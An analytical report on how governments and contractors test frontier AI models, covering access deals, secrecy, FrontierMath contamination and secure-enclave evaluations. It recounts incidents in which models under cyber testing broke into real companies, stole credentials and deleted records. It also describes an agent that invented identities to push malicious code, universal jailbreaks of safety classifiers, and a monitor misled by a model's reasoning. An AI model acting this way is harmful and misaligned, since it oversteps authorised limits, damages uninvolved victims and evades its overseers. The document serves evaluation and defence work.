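The US institute found o1 ten percentage points better at hacking than the best comparison model, while the UK institute found it ten points worse. Chance may explain part of this difference, since a score of 45% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. The tasks also differed, and o1 had trouble using tools, which both institutes had to work around. Using different tests covered a wider range of tasks, but neither institute checked the other's result. To do that, they would have had to run the same tasks, and the UK institute would have had to share its private ones.

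OpenAI received the findings before the release, and the public received them on 18 December. AISI did not publish its biology results. Each institute could evidently decide for itself what to withhold, even in a joint exercise.

### Deeper access to safeguards in 2025

In 2025, both developers let the institutes examine the safeguards around their models. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarises what the institutes found:

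- AISI attacked the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It had helpful-only versions and could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger. It found more than a dozen weaknesses.
- CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some conditions, let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. Its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.
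- Both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic changed the design of the classifiers in response.

A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why an attack got through and improve the next attempt, but so could a criminal. Developers gave the institutes this access under voluntary arrangements, and in return the institutes told them about flaws before anyone else could exploit them.

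### Who has signed in 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of developers with agreements to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose existing agreements CAISI had renegotiated. Meta is not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as every major American frontier lab.

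CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Officials did not say which models they had tested or what they had changed in the older agreements, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

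President Trump added a second, more secretive route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected "trusted partners". A developer can refuse, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes.

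However, the US government has other ways to stop a release. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a small part in these decisions, though it seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company had to take it offline. A developer that volunteers a model for testing cannot be sure officials won't use the results against it, but refusing might make them suspicious.

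### Political control and secrecy

CAISI's recent history shows how easily politicians can interfere with a state tester:

- In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he used to work.
- In May, the Commerce Department deleted the announcement of the three new agreements within a week, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports.
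- In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
- In October, the White House planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two presidential advisers (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

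ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing. Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs both. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. But more influence inside government wouldn't help the public judge a model if the centre's findings stayed secret.

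A developer might worry that a government will have to disclose what it learns. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a competitor, request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and classified material, so it is unlikely to expose a model's design. The US government has withheld even the rules of its tests. It finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Officials later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached that month (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

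Some secrecy is sensible for a hacking test. The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers. This would take extra time, but it would let outsiders check the test without making it public.

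### The international network's advice to evaluators

Governments have also tried to agree on how others should test AI. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or tests of AI agents, which need the deepest access.

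The network asks little of developers. It tells evaluators how to use the access they have, but not what access to demand or how to protect a developer's secrets. It says evaluators should record the model's version, who served it and whether its safeguards were on. They should also compare early results with published scores, in case the provider is serving a degraded version of the model. This comparison could reveal an accidental fault, but a developer that wanted to cheat could make sure the scores matched.

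The network suggests keeping questions or answers private. It also wants evaluators to keep full logs of what they sent and what the model answered. Keeping these logs conflicts with a contract that forbids the tester from retaining data, such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026.

The network also recommends a practice that makes private questions harder to protect. It suggests that evaluators use 70–80% of their questions to find the prompts and settings that suit a model, and save the rest for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 150 for tuning and 50 for the score. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the 150 tuning questions pass through them repeatedly before the final test. A score based on 50 questions is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way for a model that gets half of them right. The network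 describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could tune on similar public questions instead.

### Compelled access in the European Union

Until August 2026, the European Commission had to rely on AI companies to offer it access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to Mythos. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, although it has no legal power to demand a model (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). AISI's technical skill and record of useful help had gained it more access than legislation had yet gained the EU.

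The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how a case can escalate:

1. The AI Office demands documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act.
2. If the answers are not enough, it can test the model itself under Article 92. The Act allows it to request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts.
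3. It can require the developer to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs a test. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

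The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. It asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that each request was titled "Simple request for information". That title is misleading. Companies may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, but Mondaq describes requests about general-purpose models as binding and warns of fines for ignoring them.

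These requests were for information, not for a model to test. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its reach is also limited because the Act covers only models that developers place on the EU market. A developer that kept a model out of Europe would lose European customers, but the Commission would have a weaker claim to test the model.

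Developers that must hand over secrets have some legal protection. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone who helps it apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy, even after they leave. These rules are firmer than a typical promise in a voluntary agreement, but they are no evidence that the Commission can keep hackers away from a powerful model. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure such access, its spokesman gave no details.

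Compulsion also has practical limits. A fine can make a developer open an API, but it is less likely to get the kind of help AISI received in 2025, when engineers explained their safeguards and repaired them during testing. A reluctant developer might answer only the exact question or supply the most cautious version of its model. The AI Office's whistleblower channel could expose this. OpenAI's employees can use it even if they are not on the list of people OpenAI lets an evaluator question.

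### Trust questions for state testers

| | Negotiated access (US and UK) | Compelled access (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the model? | The institute, and in the US evaluators from other agencies; one institute may pass results to the other | The AI Office and any experts it appoints, under a legal duty of confidentiality |
| Who can see the test? | The developer, if the test runs on its servers; a classified environment can prevent this | The developer, unless the Commission runs the model in its own test environment |
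| Who can falsify the result? | The developer, by supplying a different model; officials, by altering or suppressing findings | The same parties, though the developer risks a fine |
| Who can cut off access? | The developer can refuse; the government can withdraw the institute's money or staff | The developer can refuse only by risking a fine or leaving the EU market |
| Who decides what is published? | The institute, unless ministers or the White House overrule it | The Commission, within its duty to protect trade secrets |

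## When a shared evaluator fails

The five trust questions concern only the parties that agree to a test. In 2026, models under test at two evaluators, Irregular and the UK's AISI, acted against companies and people who had not agreed to the tests. Irregular was working for at least four competing developers, and models from four of them broke out of its exercises.

### One contractor, four developers

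Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how well a model can break into them. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information, the flag, from another machine. Developers usually switch off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, so the exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how this went wrong. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic put this down to a misunderstanding between the two companies. All three of the breaches it disclosed on 30 July involved Irregular's environment:

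- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

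In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment of the four cases, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the same partner had built all the tests. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, a detail that was missing from the July account.

OpenAI (2026) described a similar case in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, published on 4 August. One of its models attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. According to CTV News, Meta said the next day that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited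 an unnamed source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems.

Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal story, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's reason for staying silent, which was that its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time. That is a weak reason, because Gemini stopped only after it was inside. Google did make sure that the three companies knew, its security vice president Heather Adkins said in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

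Such runs are rare and hard to find. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July review found six among 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random tenth of those transcripts would have had only a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts. Its July search also missed the transcripts that contained the fourth breach, so it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

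### AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because human attackers download tools as they work, and it wanted its tests to be realistic. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, which tested seven models on two simulated networks from 25 July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

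In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These shares aren't a reliable comparison of the two models, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An evaluator that tests rivals' models side by side therefore has to isolate the models from each other, as well as keep each developer's secrets from the others.

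AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but set no limits on what they could do online. Clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Some prompts also contained an error that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. This error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where the prompt was correct.

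AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the runs began. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

### Who noticed, and who took the blame

| Case | Internet access | Who noticed | Time to public disclosure | Who took responsibility |
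|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three breaches | Open by mistake in Irregular's environment; Anthropic's prompt denied it | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Over three months for the earliest; six days after discovery | Anthropic, which approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | The same | Anthropic, in August | About eight months | Anthropic, which also faulted its models |
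| OpenAI | Open by mistake; the model's instructions denied it | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Six days after that notice | OpenAI cited Irregular's misconfiguration but promised to review its own practices |
| Meta | Open by mistake | Irregular told developers in late July | About a week after that notice | Meta blamed Irregular |
| Google | Open by mistake | Irregular told developers in late July | About four months; seven weeks after that notice | Google said its safeguards had worked |
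| AISI | Open on purpose | AISI's security team | Seven days after discovery | AISI, which said its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour |

None of the victims appears in the third column. The two companies that Anthropic reached first had not detected the intrusions and might never have learned of them if the developers and evaluators had not done their own searches.

Irregular published its account later in August. It attributed the matching name to "human oversight" and said its staff normally check that a fictional company doesn't exist. It gave no total number of incidents and argued that its customers' disclosures all concerned the same issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several break-ins with the same cause are still separate incidents. He also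 noticed that Irregular implied three explanations for the matching name: a failed check, a website too obscure for anyone to be expected to find, and a website that might have appeared after the test was written. Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last.

Irregular said it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google had not yet done so. It confirmed its three breaches weeks later. A contractor with several clients has good reason to let each one disclose its own incidents, but outsiders then don't learn the full extent of a failure until the last client does so. Contracts could prevent this by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish the number of incidents without naming the client.

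Responsibility is also hard to divide because the environment and the model both contributed. In July, Anthropic called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It later withdrew that view and now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

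This affects how evaluators and developers share the blame. If a well-behaved model would have stopped, Irregular's mistake was only part of the cause, and a developer that blames its contractor is ignoring its own part. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular can settle which of them pays, but the victims who lost data did not sign it. In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether any authority was investigating or any victim was considering legal action.

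Few organisations have the skill and access to investigate a failed evaluator, so another shared evaluator tends to do it. METR is investigating Anthropic's four breaches under an extendable eight-week agreement. It gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. AISI also planned a review by METR. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic covers a different subject, how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

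### New conditions for outside tests

In its August statement, OpenAI promised to review, over the following weeks, how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test and how quickly to report an incident. The statement set no final conditions for evaluators. OpenAI also planned to discuss common practices with government institutes, evaluators and other developers, and to contribute to a white paper that Irregular was writing.

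Anthropic went further. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for what Reuters reported as "several weeks". On 31 August, Anthropic announced that they had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

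1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API. Check this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution within the rules.
4. State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

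Under the fourth condition, evaluators should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox fails to block access. If the model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it may conclude that whatever it has reached is part of the simulation.

Evaluators can ask for internet access when a test needs it. Anthropic will then work with them to see whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. AISI has adopted a similar rule that its staff must justify internet access each time. It will also add live monitoring and check that tasks are solvable.

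Live monitoring is hard because ordinary security software flags attacks, which the model is supposed to carry out in these tests. The monitor therefore needs information about the scope of the exercise. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour.

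The conditions also take time that evaluators often don't have. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Anthropic wants partners to probe their sandboxes at length before they start, so developers will have to hand over models earlier or accept fewer tests. Irregular also plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers. That should prevent misunderstandings like the one with Anthropic, but it makes the tests somewhat less private, because a developer that approves the setup learns more about the test its model is about to take.

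### The developer that owned the test

FrontierMath shows a different kind of failure, in which the developer being tested had the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, released this collection of original maths problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

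In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, explained the arrangement on the forum LessWrong after complaints that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

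There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it would have had an advantage, because a developer can use a test to choose between versions of a model without training on it. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024 and Epoch used an updated set of problems.

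Epoch made two main changes. It promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would have access to their problems, and for what purpose. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model scores much higher on the other problems than on these 50, exposure to the answers has probably raised its score.

A test on 50 problems with withheld answers can reveal only a large advantage from having the answers to the rest. Suppose a model solves 40% of the 250 problems whose answers its developer holds, and 20% of the 50 whose answers are withheld. The gap of 20 points is about three times its standard error of 6.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model solves 30% of the 50 instead, the gap is 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it. OpenAI would also still see the 50 questions and could pay mathematicians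 to solve them.

A developer can fund a private test set without these problems if the evaluator owns the questions, the contract forbids using them to train or select models, and the funder's identity is public. The evaluator gives up some bargaining power by insisting on these terms. OpenAI wanted to use the questions it was paying for, and it might have declined to fund them if it could not see them.

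### The cost of concentration

One fault at Irregular affected four of its clients, even though the company is tiny compared with them. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate model failures. The supply chain is only part of the problem, because AISI's incident had nothing to do with Irregular and Anthropic has since faulted its own models, but that part grows when developers share an evaluator.

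A simple model with assumed numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose six developers share secrets in pairs, which takes 15 links. Each link has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, and a breach exposes both developers on that link. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%,

and the expected number of exposures is 15 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.6. This counts a developer twice if two of its links fail. Now suppose the six use one hub, and a breach there exposes all of them. If the hub's yearly risk is 10%, the expected number is 6 × 0.1, which is also 0.6.

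The hub is breached less often than the links, but each breach exposes all six developers. The chance that all six lose secrets in the same year is 10% with the hub and about 1 in 7,000 with separate links. This difference matters little to an individual developer, whose own chance of exposure is 10% with the hub and 9.6% with five links. It should matter a great deal to a government that worries about every leading model leaking at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of developers exposed, the hub would have to cut its risk to about 3.8% to do no more harm than the links.

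The calculation treats the links as independent, but one flaw could affect all six developers, even without a hub, if they copy the same contract and use the same software. The 2% and 10% figures are also assumptions. A hub can afford better security than a two-person team managing one link, but it is also a more attractive target. Finally, the calculation assumes that a breach of the hub exposes all six developers. If separate teams and codenames of the kind METR uses limited each breach to two developers, the hub's expected exposures would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

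A developer can also lose secrets without a breach. In a direct deal, a rival sees some of the material by design, which the model does not count as a loss. With a hub, only the hub sees it. A developer that fears its competitors more than hackers might therefore accept a hub with a fairly high risk of a breach.

Shared evaluators can spread warnings as well as faults. Anthropic found its first three breaches on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different contractor, the others would have learned nothing about their own tests from Anthropic's discovery. But sharing an evaluator had not made anyone more watchful. The first known breach had happened in January, and neither Irregular nor any of its clients raised the alarm for six months.

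When a shared evaluator fails, work also stops for everyone who depends on it. Developers can keep a second evaluator in reserve, but it needs to know their systems well enough to take over quickly, and paying for that reduces the savings from sharing.

Finally, the model includes only harm to developers, while the victims in Irregular's case were outsiders. The risk to outsiders depends more on the number of test runs than on the number of evaluators. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, six developers that each ordered 10,000 runs a year could together expect two or three of their 60,000 runs to break into a real company. Dividing the runs among six equally careful evaluators would not change that figure.

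## Secure hardware in place of a trusted evaluator

Developers and evaluators could rely less on human intermediaries by running tests inside a secure enclave. The developer sends in its weights, the evaluator sends in its questions, and only an agreed result comes out. If the enclave works as intended, neither party sees the other's secrets, which solves the two-sided disclosure problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models in this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

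### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave has to stop the host from reading a customer's data or secretly running a different program.

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. No software can read the key, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

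Attestation protects against a substituted program. It is a hardware-signed statement of exactly which software an enclave is running, and it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
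2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. A user sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number (which shows that the report is new) and a temporary public key that the enclave has just created.
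4. The user checks the signature and the hashes, then uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection to that enclave.

A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but users also need to know which one. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file with the same hash. If the operator substituted another program, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the original and comparing hashes. Users still have to trust the processor's lowest-level software, which Intel and AMD keep secret.

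The program also has to be safe to use. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the code. Enclave software therefore omits remote logins and most ways of sending data out.

### From two millionaires to a double-blind test

Trask and colleagues introduce the method with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and upload their balances. The answer still reveals some information, because a millionaire with $5 million who learns that she is richer also learns that the other has less than $5 million.

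Testing an AI model is harder because the programs are secret too. A developer doesn't want outsiders to read the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. But even secret code consists mostly of basic operations from open-source libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. Trask and colleagues let each party redact parts of its code as long as the redacted parts use only operations from an allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the developer's hidden code cannot pass on the test questions.

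PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the process:

1. The developer can publish a mock version of its model, which accepts the same inputs but contains none of the real weights. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. Its only extra power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
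4. Each party encrypts its code and secret files and uploads them.
5. The enclave confirms that any redacted code keeps to the allow-list. Each party reads the rest of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed output, such as an overall score, to one or both of them.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its keys.

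The allow-list doesn't stop secrets from leaving in the output. If the developer receives the score, its hidden code can make the model answer certain questions wrongly so that the score encodes part of the test. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits, or about one character of text. If the developer received a right-or-wrong mark for each question, it could extract 200 bits, or 25 characters, per run. The parties can limit this by releasing only totals, restricting the number of runs or sending the results only to the evaluator.

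### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined first tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

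The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the time. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They also found the technical details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that shows a website is secure.

The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would have mattered for Claude. The allow-list for redacted code is meant to solve this problem.

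### Gemini's double-blind tests in 2026

The 2026 pilot used material that was actually secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered dangers such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

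Both tests used the same type of Google Cloud machine, with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so the evaluator received more than an overall score. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

This arrangement also makes distillation harder to detect, because Google could not examine the prompts. The parties could write a limit on the number of prompts into the code they both approve.

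Trask and colleagues publish no scores, costs or running times. The pilot is good evidence that organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but the public learns nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

They say that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, a figure they take from a 2023 Nvidia article. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger effect on the same type of machine. Without enclave protection, the machine produced 18% more text per second with one open model and 21% more with another. Protection also lengthened the wait for the first token by 22% and 28%.

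Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, they measured a slowdown of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Protection adds a small delay every time the processor sends the GPU a job. In their simulation, a model that sent 181 jobs one at a time took 2.4 times as long per step, but bundling the jobs reduced this to 1.04 times.

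The 5% figure is therefore achievable, but evaluators shouldn't assume it. A larger overhead would still be affordable for most tests. If the computing for a test normally costs $10,000, a 20% overhead adds $2,000, which may be less than the legal fees. Trask and colleagues also see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

Model size is a harder limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model of about 2 terabytes would fill 25 H100s. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for models that need several terabytes. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model across eight B200s with a slowdown of about 3%, but they didn't measure enclaves spread over several servers, which the largest models may need. The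 2024 team also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal information about a model.

The US government is also interested in the method. In March 2026, its AI testing centre, CAISI, agreed to research private evaluation methods with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The agreement covers tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay secret, including for national security reasons. CAISI plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

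### When the developer owns the cloud

Trask and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude. But in the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the company with the most reason to read the questions also controlled the machines. In principle, Google would still have needed help from Intel or Nvidia, or a flaw in the system, to read the questions.

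The team partly addresses this problem by admitting that the pilot fell short of its own design in three ways:

- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The design asks each party to verify the report independently.
- Nobody outside Google could reproduce the exact enclave software, because each build requires private signing keys. The source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process.
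- Gemini needed some proprietary code that the team could not replace with open-source components in the time available. AVERI could not inspect all of it, and the allow-list did not cover it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

The team plans to work on these weaknesses but does not discuss the conflict of interest between Google's two roles or suggest running the test in someone else's cloud. Isaac and colleagues say without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports the weaker claim that Google would have had to tamper with the system to see them.

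That is still better than an ordinary API test, where prompts can end up in training data because someone forgot to turn off logging. Reading the prompts from an enclave would take deliberate effort, and anyone who helped could later report it.

A neutral host would remove the conflict. The 2024 rehearsal ran in Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the UK institute. Google might be reluctant to put Gemini's weights in a competitor's data centre, but a cloud company that trains no models of its own would have less reason to steal the weights.

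### Attacks on enclaves

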